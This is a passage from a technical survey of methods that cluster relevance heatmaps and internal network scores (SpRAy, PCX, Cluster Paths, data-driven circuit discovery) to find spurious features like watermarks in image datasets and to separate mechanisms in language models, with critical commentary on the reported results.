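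Shrinking the images puts the photographs at a further disadvantage to the heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues shrank the photographs by ordinary interpolation, which blurs a small watermark into its surroundings, but they shrank the heatmaps by summing the relevance in each cell, which preserves the total. A method that looked for small repeated details in the original photographs might well have found the watermark.

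The comparison between the two models avoids this objection. The researchers used the same horse photographs for both models and reduced both sets of heatmaps to the same grid, but only the Fisher vector model's heatmaps formed watermark clusters. The presence of the watermark in the data was therefore not enough to produce these clusters. The comparison is imperfect because the two models required different LRP rules. The rule for the Fisher vector model spreads relevance evenly over whole patches, so its heatmaps are coarser and may be easier to cluster. Still, the edited photographs point to the same difference between the models.

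Clustering the aeroplane photographs themselves gave one group of aeroplanes against a clear blue sky, and the rest mostly showed aeroplanes on the ground at airports. Clustering the network's heatmaps separated out only some of the sky photographs, because of their padded borders rather than the sky in general. From the photograph clusters alone, an analyst would have learned that the class contains two kinds of scene, but not that the network was using the borders in one of them.

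In the Atari games, the raw frames formed many small clusters, mostly short stretches of play. The heatmaps formed fewer, larger clusters because they leave out screen changes that have little influence on the network's next move.

Clustering the inputs alongside the heatmaps is still useful. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) does this with brain scans, reducing both to the same resolution before applying spectral clustering. A group that appears only in the heatmaps is more likely to come from how the model uses the scans, whereas one that appears in both may just reflect a difference between the scans.

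## Searching large datasets for suspicious clusters

PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, few enough for Lapuschkin and colleagues to look at the eigenvalues of each one. The most widely used version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images. Reading a thousand eigenvalue plots is slow, so Anders, Marinč and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis*, introduced a score that ranks the classes to help decide which to examine more closely. The paper is the first version of *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, which grew much longer in 2020 and appeared in *Information Fusion* in 2022.

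### A score for each class

The researchers used a VGG-16 network pretrained on ImageNet to compute an LRP map of the correct class for each of the roughly 1,300 training images in a class. All the maps measured 224 by 224 pixels, so they skipped SpRAy's pooling step. They linked each map to its 10 nearest neighbours because smaller values, including the 8 given by the logarithm rule, broke the graph into too many fragments. Larger values made little difference. They kept 32 eigenvectors, so each map became a list of 32 numbers.

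They then ran K-means on these lists for every number of clusters from 2 to 30, and measured how well each clustering separated the maps. The measure comes from *Fisher discriminant analysis*, which looks for the direction in which groups are far apart compared with their internal spread. Write $\mu_k$ for the mean of cluster $C_k$ and $\mu$ for the mean of all the maps. The spread within clusters and the spread between them are

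$$S_w = \sum_k \sum_{x \in C_k} (x-\mu_k)(x-\mu_k)^\top, \qquad S_b = \sum_k (\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top,$$

and the score of a clustering with $K$ clusters is

$$J_K = \max_v \frac{v^\top S_b\, v}{v^\top S_w\, v}.$$

The class's overall score, $\tau$, is the mean of $J_K$ over the 29 clusterings, so nobody has to choose $K$.

Suppose each map were a single number, and a class had six maps at −1, 0, 1, 9, 10 and 11. The natural clusters have means of 0 and 10, and the overall mean is 5. The spread between clusters is 25 + 25 = 50 and the spread within them is 2 + 2 = 4, so the score is 50/4 = 12.5. Six evenly spaced maps at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, split in the middle, score 1.125. K-means returns as many clusters as the analyst requests, so even maps with no real groups can score above zero. A score is therefore useful mainly for comparison with other classes.

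The printed formula gives every cluster the same weight in $S_b$, while textbook versions usually weight clusters by size. A small, distant cluster can therefore raise the score as much as a large one, which suits a search for rare confounders.

### Why a high score is only a hint

The laptop class had the highest $\tau$, at 4.77, followed by stethoscopes at 1.28. The most separate laptop cluster consists of computer-rendered laptops, all drawn from the same angle on a white background, with different pictures on their lids. Sliding doors had the lowest $\tau$, at 0.41, and their heatmaps formed no distinct groups.

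Heatmaps that highlight a watermark or border form a tight cluster because the mark usually stays in one place, but near-identical photographs of a legitimate object can also form one. For the class of swimming trunks, Anders and colleagues clustered relevance at an intermediate layer of the network, where this class separated best. They then left out each of the 32 clusters in turn and recomputed $\tau$ to find which ones drove the class's score. The two that mattered most contained legitimate pictures of swimming trunks. Only the third was suspicious, so an analyst who opened just the top cluster would have missed it. Every picture in the third cluster showed a man's upper body, which often appears alongside trunks but should not count as evidence for them.

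The researchers also checked the ranking by manually inspecting the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 random ones, and judging whether each contained a likely confounder. They computed the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a class with a confounder has a higher $\tau$ than a class without one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was high among the top 20 classes and close to chance in the other two groups. Anders and colleagues conclude that a high $\tau$ is an excellent indicator of Clever Hans behaviour, but a low $\tau$ does not rule it out, since the bottom 20 also contained some cases.

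The first half of that conclusion seems generous. The 63 randomly chosen classes could have any score, so they are the fairest test of a ranking over the whole dataset, and $\tau$ did hardly better than chance on them. That estimate is noisy because confounders were rare in the group, and the judgements were subjective, as the researchers acknowledge. The check supports using $\tau$ to choose which classes to inspect first, but not to decide when to stop inspecting.

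### Planting a known confounder

Researchers can test a search method by *poisoning* the training data, which means deliberately planting a confounder, so that they know what the search should find. Anders and colleagues did this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each digit in turn, they added a coloured tint to 20% of that digit's training images and to no others, then trained a network on the data. They then tinted every test image. A network that had learned to rely on the colour would mistake other digits for the one tinted in training.

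Apart from the digit 1, every digit with a high $\tau$ had an accuracy below 30% on the tinted images, compared with 98 to 99% on clean ones, and every digit that stayed above 50% had a $\tau$ near zero. The digit 1 had a high $\tau$ although the tint caused comparatively little confusion, possibly because an LRP score depends on the pixel's own value, so a tint can change a heatmap without changing the prediction much. The method missed the digit 8, whose $\tau$ was close to zero even though the network often mistook tinted digits for an 8.

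Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They paired each class with the one before it and trained networks to tell the two apart, five on clean data and five on poisoned data. In the poisoned data, half the images of one class had a 2-by-2-pixel grey box in the top left corner. For testing, they put the box on every image of the other class.

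The poisoned networks were consistently less accurate on this test than the clean ones, so they had learned to use the box. But $\tau$ rose considerably in only some of the ten pairings. That is disappointing, because a fixed mark in a fixed corner of half the images is an easy target. The 2026 paper's description of $\tau$ as a "weak indicator" fits the evidence better than "excellent".

### What the search found in ImageNet

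Using the ranking, Anders and colleagues found strange features in ImageNet's classes. Some pictures of stoles (a kind of shawl) had digitally rounded corners, and others showed the stole on a mannequin with a wooden head. Pictures of garbage trucks had a yellow watermark in the bottom left corner, those of stethoscopes had bars at the top and bottom, and those of mountain bikes had a grey border. Pictures of cartons had two watermarks, one of them in Chinese characters across the middle. Other images were ordinary photographs with jigsaw patterns pasted over them, in at least three variants.

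Laptops, stethoscopes and stoles were among the seven highest-scoring classes in the 2019 list. The other four classes were outside the top seven. They included jigsaw puzzles, where the feature had by far the largest effect.

To measure these effects, the researchers pasted each feature onto images from other classes, usually 2,000 of them, and recorded how the feature's own class changed in probability and in rank among the network's 1,000 classes. They also painted over the feature in validation images that already had it.

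| Feature and class | Places gained when added | Change in probability when added | Change in probability when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded corners, stole | 58 | +0.0004 | −0.18 |
| Mannequin head, stole | 106 | +0.008 | −0.37 |
| Jigsaw pattern 1 | 221 | +0.016 | −0.01 |
| Jigsaw pattern 2 | 356 | +0.84 | −0.92 |
| Jigsaw pattern 3 | 356 | +0.95 | −0.93 |
| Grey border, mountain bike | −101 | +0.0001 | +0.02 |

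Two of the jigsaw patterns almost entirely determine the prediction. The network's reliance on them is partly justified, because in many of these pictures the pasted pattern is the only sign of a jigsaw puzzle. Removing it from a photograph of ladybirds leaves an ordinary photograph of ladybirds, so the network is right to change its answer.

The grey border shows that a convincing cluster can mislead. The affected heatmaps highlighted the border and lay well apart from the rest, but removing the border made almost no difference, and adding it moved "mountain bike" down about 101 places in the ranking. Anders and colleagues noticed similar borders in other classes, such as espresso makers and guillotines, so the border may also count as evidence for those classes.

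The two features of the stole class fall in between. Removing either one noticeably lowered the class's probability but lowered its rank by less than one place on average, so the network could usually still recognise the stole. Those averages come from only 10 and 13 images.

The same features also received relevance in sample images for two other networks, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121. This suggests that the networks use these features because of the training data rather than a quirk of VGG-16. Some of ImageNet's validation images also contain the jigsaw patterns, so using them raises a network's score on the standard accuracy test.

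### From cluster labels to repairs

Once a person has judged a cluster suspicious, they can use its membership list to label the images in the cluster as affected and the other images of the class as clean. *Class Artifact Compensation* (ClArC), which Anders and colleagues added in the 2020 version, uses these labels to model the confounder and then reduce its influence.

One variant, A-ClArC (the A stands for "augmentative"), adds the confounder to images from every class and trains the network further. The confounder then no longer points to one class, so the network has little reason to rely on it. For a watermark, adding it is ordinary image editing:

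$$h(x)_i = (1-\alpha_i)\,x_i + \alpha_i z_i,$$

where $x_i$ is a pixel of the image, $z_i$ the matching pixel of the watermark, and $\alpha_i$ the watermark's opacity there, which is zero everywhere outside it.

A mannequin head appears in different places and poses, so a fixed overlay does not describe it well. For such cases, ClArC trains a linear classifier to separate affected images from clean ones using their activations at a layer inside the network. The classifier's weight vector $v$, scaled to length 1, gives the direction in which the confounder shifts the activations. This direction is called a *concept activation vector*. A-ClArC mixes it into the activations of random images and retrains only the later layers, so that the direction still represents the confounder.

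P-ClArC ("projective") needs no retraining of the network. It replaces the part of the activations that lies along $v$ with the average for clean images, $z$:

$$h(x) = x - v v^\top x + v v^\top z.$$

With $v = (1, 0)$, $x = (5, 2)$ and $z = (1, 3)$, the result is (1, 2), and only the first number changes. (The 2020 preprint has a minus sign before the last term, which would give −1 instead of the clean average of 1 and is probably a mistake.) Because the network keeps its old weights and cannot learn better features, Anders and colleagues do not expect P-ClArC to improve performance on new data.

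Both variants depend on labels that separate the artifact from other features. Every stole picture with rounded corners also shows the same person in the same blue stole, so no classifier trained on these labels can isolate the corners. Applying P-ClArC at a late layer mainly reduced the relevance of the stole and even increased that of the corners.

### What the repairs achieved

The earliest trial, from 2019, used garbage trucks and four other classes. The researchers fine-tuned VGG-16 on two versions of the data, one unchanged and one with the yellow watermark on every image. The repaired network, trained on the watermarked version, scored 99.8% on unchanged validation images, and the other network scored 98.2%. When every validation image had the watermark, they scored 99.8% and 96.4%. There were only 250 validation images, so the first gap is about four images.

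The 2020 version repeated the experiment with 100 classes and more confounders. This time the garbage truck watermark hardly affected either network, and A-ClArC helped very slightly at best. It clearly helped with the Chinese characters on cartons and with the jigsaw pattern, where accuracy on fully poisoned images recovered to about 50%. It helped a little with the mannequin head but not visibly with the rounded corners. Accuracy on the original images did not suffer.

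A-ClArC scored much better when applied inside the network, far outperforming ordinary further training on all four confounders shown. These tests are partly circular, however, because Anders and colleagues poisoned the validation data by adding the same vector $v$ that they had used for the repair. A good score therefore shows that the network now ignores $v$, whether or not $v$ represents the confounder. They recognised this and compared heatmaps as a second check. For a coloured pattern in pictures of ocarinas (a small wind instrument), the score was good, but the heatmaps showed that the network still partly used the pattern.

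The circularity is even stronger for P-ClArC, which by design removes whatever lies along $v$. In ISIC 2019, a dataset of skin lesions, colourful plasters appear only next to benign moles, so a network that relies on them could mistake a cancer beside a plaster for something harmless. Adding $v$ at an early layer reduced the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.30. P-ClArC restored it to 0.96, largely because removing everything along $v$ also removes what was added. Better evidence comes from the heatmaps of sample images, where a correction at a later layer moved relevance from the plasters to the moles.

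On Adience, a dataset of faces, the researchers tried to stop a network from using shirt collars as a sign that a face was male. They picked the example images by hand, all of them male. A correction at a late layer fixed 8.4% of the network's errors on men and introduced errors for 0.4% of the men it had classified correctly. For women, the figures were 3.1% and 0.9%. The network was initially about 94% accurate. If that held for both sexes, the correction would fix the classifications of about 2 in every 1,000 women and break those of about 8, and overall accuracy did fall. In one picture, the correction treated a pearl necklace as a collar.

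These experiments showed that cluster labels can guide a repair, at least for large and consistent features. Delzer and Bender have since tested repairs that use SpRAy labels in their reproducibility study.

### The software and the person using it

Anders and colleagues have released the whole procedure as three free programs. *Zennit* computes attribution maps for networks written with the PyTorch library. It specialises in LRP, which works best with different rules for different layers, and it can temporarily rewrite parts of a network that LRP cannot handle directly. *CoRelAy* computes the distances, eigenvectors and clusters. It stores intermediate results, so an analyst can try another number of clusters without starting again. *ViRelAy* displays the results on an interactive web page, which shows each heatmap as a point in a scatter plot, along with the eigenvalues and the number of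 members in each cluster. The analyst can select points to see the images, their heatmaps or one laid over the other, and can share a link to the selection.

The 2026 paper by Anders and colleagues demonstrates the programs on the PASCAL VOC horses. The user first compares the scatter plots of several classes. Birds form one even cloud, while horses have a few small groups away from the main one. When the user opens one of these groups and switches on the heatmaps, the familiar watermark appears. The other small groups have slightly different versions of it.

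The programs run the calculations, but the user chooses the distance measure, the clustering method and the type of plot, and must then work out what the images in a group have in common. Judging whether that feature is a confounder requires knowledge of the subject. For example, a radiologist might recognise a mark on a scan as a sign of disease when a programmer would take it for a printing error.

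Classes that look unremarkable also need care. In the first preprint of *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*, Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021) suggested that the even cloud of bird heatmaps could mean the classifier had learned a coherent and robust strategy. In the 2026 version, they conclude only that the heatmaps are broadly similar. The newer wording is safer, because the boat heatmaps in the same dataset also formed one main group, even though the classifier was recognising boats by the water.

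## Clustering relevance inside the network

SpRAy groups heatmaps by where the relevance lies in the picture, so it can put a watermark and a horse's hoof in the same cluster if both are in the bottom left corner. Newer methods try to avoid this by clustering relevance scores from inside the network.

### From pixels to channels

Each layer of a convolutional network, the usual kind in the image experiments so far, slides a set of small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of activations, known as a *channel*. The filter is the same at every position, so a channel that responds to feathers responds to them in the left corner and in the right corner alike. LRP passes through all the layers on its way to the pixels, and the analyst can stop it at one of them and add up the relevance in each channel:

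$$\nu_c = \sum_{u,v} R_{c,u,v}.$$

Here $R_{c,u,v}$ is the relevance of channel $c$ at row $u$ and column $v$. The list of these sums for one prediction is its *concept relevance vector*. ("Concept" is a slightly hopeful name for whatever makes a channel respond.)

Suppose one channel responds to watermarks and another to hooves. If the network relied on a watermark in one photograph and a hoof in another, their vectors might be (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8). The two heatmaps could be identical, but the cosine distance between the vectors is 1. Channels can also separate overlapping features. The Chinese characters in ImageNet's carton pictures lie on top of the cardboard, so a pixel score there combines evidence from both, but one channel may respond to the characters and another to the box.

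A channel can respond to more than one thing, however, and if one channel responds to both watermarks and hooves, the problem returns. Adding up the scores within a channel also discards their location, and positive and negative relevance can cancel, as in pooling. For the aeroplane pictures with padded borders, the same channels might respond to sky in the border and to sky elsewhere, so their totals would not show that the relevance lay along the edge. The analyst can recover the location afterwards by letting LRP pass relevance through a single channel, which gives a heatmap for that channel. To find out what the channel responds to, the analyst looks at the training images in which it received the most relevance.

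### A Gaussian mixture for each class

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, cluster these vectors with a method called Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX). The analyst picks a layer, computes the concept relevance vector of every training image in a class $k$, and fits a *Gaussian mixture* to the vectors:

$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k \, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k), \qquad \lambda_i^k \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i^k = 1.$$

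Each term $\mathcal{N}$ is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution centred at $\mu_i^k$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_i^k$ describes its spread in each direction and which channels tend to rise and fall together. The weight $\lambda_i^k$ is roughly the share of the class's images that belong to that Gaussian. Each centre is a *prototype*, which PCX treats as one prediction strategy. Since a centre is an average, PCX displays the closest training image in its place.

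A new prediction gets a score for how ordinary it is, the log-likelihood $L^k(\nu) = \log p^k(\nu)$. SpRAy has no direct equivalent, because its graph contains only the heatmaps that went into it. For a single cloud, the log-likelihood is

$$-\tfrac12 (\nu-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\nu-\mu)$$

plus a constant that depends on $\Sigma$. Take a flamingo prototype with a relevance of 0.6 for redness and 0.2 for water, where each varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently of the other. A new flamingo with 0.4 for redness and 0.5 for water is two standard deviations low on the first and three high on the second. The expression comes to $-(4+9)/2 = -6.5$, so the density is $e^{-6.5}$, or about 0.15%, of its value at the prototype. The difference $\nu - \mu = (-0.2, 0.3)$ shows the reason: the network used redness less than usual and water more. Dreyer and colleagues give a real case of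 this kind, a rather pale flamingo with a lot of water behind it.

Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the covariance estimate becomes unstable when data are scarce. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, so each cloud's covariance matrix contains 131,328 separate numbers. An ImageNet class provides about 1,300 training images for estimating them, while a class in CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs they also used, provides about 30. The analyst also has to choose the number of prototypes, and Dreyer and colleagues leave an automatic rule for this to future work.

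### Relevance against activation

A simpler method would skip LRP and cluster the channels' activations. Dreyer and colleagues compared the two methods on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, three standard image networks trained on ImageNet. In one test, they took eight related classes, such as eight kinds of cat or eight terriers, made one prototype for each, and checked how often a held-out prediction was closest to the right prototype. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. In another test, the method had to recognise that a prediction came from another species of the same family. The table gives the results for the three networks in the order above, averaged over each network's layers.

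| Test | LRP relevance | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions matched to the right prototype | 56%, 67%, 71% | 25%, 42%, 36% |
| AUC for recognising other species | 0.71, 0.79, 0.83 | 0.56, 0.61, 0.60 |
| Similarity of prototypes from different parts of the data | 0.92, 0.91, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.93 |
| Loss of class score as the prototype's top channels are switched off | 12.2, 14.2, 7.4 | 11.1, 13.1, 5.9 |

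Relevance does clearly better than activations on the first two tests. These tests somewhat favour relevance, because LRP starts from the score of a particular class, so the resulting vector carries information about which class that was, while activations do not depend on any class score. The tests also use whole classes as stand-ins for strategies. Telling lynxes from leopards is a different task from finding two ways of recognising a lynx, which is the purpose of having several prototypes within one class.

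The last row comes closer to testing what the network uses, and the gap there is much smaller. Activation prototypes were more stable for two of the three networks. For VGG-16 and ResNet-18, multiplying each activation by its gradient gave almost the same results as full LRP, but for EfficientNet-B0 it matched only 51% of predictions to the right prototype, compared with 71% for LRP.

The clustering algorithm mattered less than the choice of scores. Replacing the Gaussian mixture with K-means and Euclidean distance left one share of correct matches at 56% and lowered the other two from 67% to 63% and from 71% to 67%. Using more prototypes per class improved matching and outlier recognition but made the prototypes less stable.

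### Ordinary predictions can still be wrong

Dreyer and colleagues also used the likelihood to recognise images from unrelated datasets. For networks trained on the birds of CUB-200, these images included rooms, landscapes, textures and ImageNet objects other than birds. PCX had an average AUC of 98.0%, compared with 92.0% for the simplest alternative, the network's confidence in its top class. Plain Euclidean distance to the nearest prototype reached 97.1%, so the covariance matrices added less than one percentage point, which is unsurprising with 30 images per class. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a method called Energy, which uses the network's raw class scores, did slightly better than PCX on average.

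These tests detect unusual predictions, so they can miss a confounder that is common in its class. In ImageNet's carton class, the most relevant channel of the class prototype responds to the Chinese watermark that Anders and colleagues had found with SpRAy. A carton picture with the watermark is therefore typical of its class and would get a high likelihood, so a filter for unusual predictions would not flag it. For this reason, Dreyer and colleagues recommend inspecting the prototypes as well as the outliers.

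Blurred images caused a real failure of this kind. Many of the training pictures for "Windsor tie" are low-resolution, and the network learned to treat blur as evidence for ties. Given a blurry picture from an unrelated dataset, it predicted "Windsor tie", and PCX classified the prediction as normal because the prototype relies on blur too. PCX still makes the mistake easy to understand, since the shared channel appears at the top of both lists.

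Whether a rarer problem counts as an anomaly or a strategy can depend on the number of prototypes, which the analyst sets. Another group of carton pictures, for example, shows cats sitting in boxes, and the network used cat features as evidence for "carton". These images were outliers when there were few prototypes, but they received their own prototype when there were more.

Inspecting the prototypes also exposed labeling errors. One prototype of "tiger cat" consisted of tigers, one of "passenger car" (a railway carriage) consisted of buses, and one of "lacewing" (an insect) consisted of Leopard Lacewing butterflies. Other prototypes showed dogs with tennis balls and lynxes behind fences.

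### Floods and cars

*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) extended PCX to two models that analyse drone pictures of a flood in Germany's Ahr valley. PIDNet marks which pixels show floodwater, and YOLOv6 draws boxes around cars. A single picture can contain many predictions, so the researchers computed a concept relevance vector for each marked area or box, then clustered the vectors.

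PIDNet needed a new LRP rule because it multiplies some signals $x$ by a gate $\sigma(g)$ between 0 and 1. For $y = x \odot \sigma(g)$, the rule sets $R_x = R_y$ and $R_g = 0$, so the signal receives all the relevance and the gate none. This keeps the total relevance constant. But a feature that affects the output only by opening or closing a gate gets no relevance, and clustering at an earlier layer could not reveal it.

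With four prototypes, the car detections divided into white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. Heydari and colleagues conclude that the model developed four different strategies for detecting cars. This is a strong conclusion given that they chose the number four themselves and took the relevance from a layer at the very start of the network, where channels mostly respond to colours and edges. Clusters from such a layer would likely differ by colour even if later layers treated white and dark cars the same way.

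The blurry group contains 11% of the training detections, and its vector has a cosine similarity of −0.98 with the average for all cars. The researchers take this as a sign of poor data and suggest warning users about any prediction that falls in the group. But a value so close to −1 is odd. Using the common features less would shrink the scores, whereas −0.98 means that nearly the whole pattern has its signs reversed. One possible cause is that LRP conserves the output score, so if an uncertain detection has a negative score, its relevance must add up to a negative number. An ordinary car pattern could then appear with its signs reversed, and the group would contain cars the model was unsure about rather than a separate way of recognising cars. A warning would still be useful, but the confidence score alone could have triggered it.

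Of the ten prototypes used for floodwater at a late layer, three corresponded to long, narrow floods, one to wide flooded plains and one to small floods at street level. Two others had little in common with the average and probably collect atypical cases.

In the most practical result, PCX flagged an error in which the detector had marked a window in a roof as a white car. PCX labelled the prediction an outlier because the channel for the side windows of white vehicles had received much more relevance than in the nearest prototype. Heydari and colleagues present this as a single example and do not report how many mistakes PCX flagged or how many correct detections it wrongly flagged.

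The channel scores were also tested by switching channels off, or on, in order of relevance and measuring how the prediction changed. On 100 validation samples, relevance from LRP and two gradient methods identified influential channels well, while ranking channels by activation was only slightly better than a random order. This supports using relevance rather than activation, but it does not test the clusters.

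### Cluster Paths

In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) cluster activations instead of relevance. They run the training images through the network and apply K-means to the activations at each of several selected layers. They then assign each new image to the nearest cluster centre at every selected layer, and the sequence of cluster numbers, such as 2→5→1, is the image's path. Images with the same path form a group.

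An activation shows that a feature is present, but not whether the network uses it. For example, a neuron with an activation of 5 and an outgoing weight of 0 contributes 0 to the output, while one with an activation of 1 and a weight of 3 contributes 3. If both activations vary in proportion to their size, the first neuron dominates the K-means distances even though it has no influence on the prediction. Two images can therefore follow different paths because of a background that doesn't affect the prediction. Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe the paths as correlational, not causal. The advantages of their method are that it covers several layers at once and requires no backward pass.

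Their first test used a planted confounder. They trained a small network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 after adding a coloured patch to each picture, usually red for cats and blue for dogs. The network scored 96.5% on test images with the same pattern and 54% when the colours were random, so it had learned the patch and almost nothing else. Nearly all of 10,000 images followed one of three paths:

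| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Mixed |

Colour and animal almost coincide in these data, so only the exceptions can show which of the two the paths follow. The first path contains 52 cats, and only two of its images lack a blue patch, so at least 50 of those cats had blue, the "dog" colour. These cats were grouped with the dogs, which shows that the paths follow colour.

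This was an easy case for activations because the network used almost nothing except the patch, so what was present was much the same as what the network used. A harder test would include a conspicuous patch that the network had learned not to use, just as the deep network made little use of the watermark in the horse photographs.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler next tested how well a path predicts the network's output. They trained a network to classify hair in photographs of celebrities as bald, black, blond, brown or grey, and then trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the network's answer from the path alone. Its predictions were correct 81% of the time with five clusters in the final layer, and about 90% with 15. But the final layer is the output layer, so its clusters would be expected to predict the output. The 78% accuracy from the intermediate layers alone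 is more informative. It shows that the paths retain much of the information in those layers, but not that the network uses the clusters to make its decision.

The paths were more sensitive to small changes in the image than the predictions were. With moderate random noise, 90% of the cluster assignments stayed the same and accuracy was 93%. When the researchers rotated images by up to 10°, shifted them by up to 5% and rescaled them by up to 10%, 77% of the assignments stayed the same and accuracy was 90%. Kroeger and Bindschaedler suggest using changes in the paths as an early warning that a model is becoming unreliable. Clustering relevance inside a network also does not automatically remove the problem of shifted patterns. PCX sums over positions, but the layers clustered here can still be sensitive to where things are in the image.

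For a larger test, the researchers applied the method to a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, trained on ImageNet. Clustering every block would have produced too many possible paths, so they used four layers with 20, 20, 20 and 100 clusters, which allow 800,000 paths. The images followed 28,712 of them. The 100 most common paths covered 17% of the images and the 1,000 most common covered 47%, so a person who read through 1,000 groups would still miss more than half the images. To speed up the reading, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini compare paths that differ in a single layer and suggest labels such as "cool blue hues".

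They also treated rare paths as a sign that an image does not belong to the training distribution. The average AUC was 0.97 on each of three datasets, against 0.73 to 0.94 for ODIN, an established method, on two of them and 0.89 on the third. These results come from a modified version of the method, which replaces each layer's activations with six summary numbers, such as the mean and the maximum, and clusters those with a Gaussian mixture. They tuned the number of clusters on a collection of random images that also supplied one of the seven out-of-distribution sets in the test, which may have raised the scores slightly.

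### Clustering the connections in a language model

Text has no equivalent of an image's fixed pixel positions, since the third word of one prompt need not correspond to the third word of another. A language model's internal parts are the same for every prompt, so their scores can be compared directly.

Researchers often explain a language model's behaviour by finding a *circuit*, a small set of internal components and connections that is enough to reproduce the behaviour. The usual procedure scores every connection on every example, averages the scores over the dataset and keeps the connections with the highest averages. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) object to the averaging because it assumes that the model handles all the examples in the same way. An average heatmap can mislead for much the same reason.

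They measure a circuit $C$ by its *faithfulness*,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, $G$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every connection carrying values from an altered prompt. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than having no circuit. Scores can fall outside this range.

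To see what averaging does, they mixed two tasks in equal parts. One was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which the prompt lists objects in boxes and the model must name the object in one of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, circuits with 5% of the connections had these scores:

| Circuit found on | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
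| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is almost useless for the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. The mixed circuit is largely a union of the other two. Of its connections, 15% occur only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its high scores could easily mistake it for one mechanism.

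This can happen within a single task too. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example with different wording or more names, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Across three models, the circuits worked in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

### From connection scores to clusters

Data-driven Circuit Discovery adds a grouping step before the averaging. The version that Rai and colleagues tested works as follows:

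1. Score every connection for each example. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 connections and Llama 3.1 8B about a million. The scores estimate how much the output would change if a connection carried its value from the altered prompt, and use averaged gradients in the manner of Integrated Gradients.
2. Keep the smallest set of connections that holds 99% of the example's total absolute score. Mark these 1 and all others 0.
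3. Reduce each list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the examples differ most.
4. Choose the number of clusters $K$ and run K-means.
5. Run an ordinary circuit search on each cluster separately.

Step 2 discards size and sign, so a connection that strongly supports the answer looks the same as one that strongly opposes it. Rai and colleagues report similar results without step 2. For step 4 they use the *gap statistic*, which compares the spread within the clusters with the spread that K-means would leave in uniformly random data. They tried every $K$ from 2 to 20, so the procedure always returns at least two clusters, as does choosing $K$ by silhouette score in GAM.

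On one mixture of tasks per model, every cluster contained examples from only one task. But the method returned too many clusters, with seven for two tasks in GPT-2, seven for three tasks in Qwen2.5 7B and eleven for four tasks in Llama. Some of the extra clusters matched variants of a task, such as a GPT-2 cluster of sentences with three names instead of two. Others split the examples in ways that did not match the variants.

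Clustering the text of the prompts would probably have separated the tasks perfectly too, because a sum looks nothing like a sentence about people going to a store. Rai and colleagues compare their clusters with random splits, not with clusters of the text. Their comparison does show that an arbitrary split doesn't produce specialized circuits. Circuits from the task clusters worked on their own task and scored near zero on almost all examples of the other, whereas circuits from random groups worked about equally well on everything.

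Variants of the same task are a better test, since their prompts look more alike. The gap statistic produced far too many clusters, a median of 10 where there were two or three variants, so the researchers set $K$ to the true number. They looked first at the seven pairs whose circuits had failed in both directions. For the task of completing sentences about people, all the examples fell into clusters dominated by one variant, and for entity binding 87 to 99% did. Random assignment would give 50%. The circuits from these clusters showed a clear division of labour in four of the seven cases and a weaker one in a fifth. Random splits showed a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random splits.

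The method thus recovers sharp differences when someone supplies the right number of clusters. This is a limitation because an analyst wouldn't know that number for an unfamiliar dataset.

### One circuit or several?

Rai and colleagues compare several specialised circuits with one general circuit by giving each test example the best score that any cluster's circuit achieves on it. This favours having many circuits, because the circuit for each example is chosen after seeing the scores, and even circuits from random groups benefit. The researchers use the comparison only to check that the circuits together cover the data, not as evidence for the clusters.

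The task mixtures better show how much grouping could help, because the researchers knew the correct grouping. They applied their main scoring method to ten pairs of tasks across the three models, giving 20 comparisons between a circuit found on one task and a circuit found on the mixture. The single-task circuit scored higher in nine, the mixed circuit in eight, and three were ties. So even a perfect grouping brought no consistent gain in faithfulness. The case for separate circuits is that they are easier to interpret, which faithfulness scores do not measure. With separate circuits, a person does not have to disentangle two mechanisms from one diagram.

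### Clustering components instead of examples

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) clusters a language model's neurons by what they do across many prompts, so each cluster contains neurons with similar roles rather than predictions with similar explanations.

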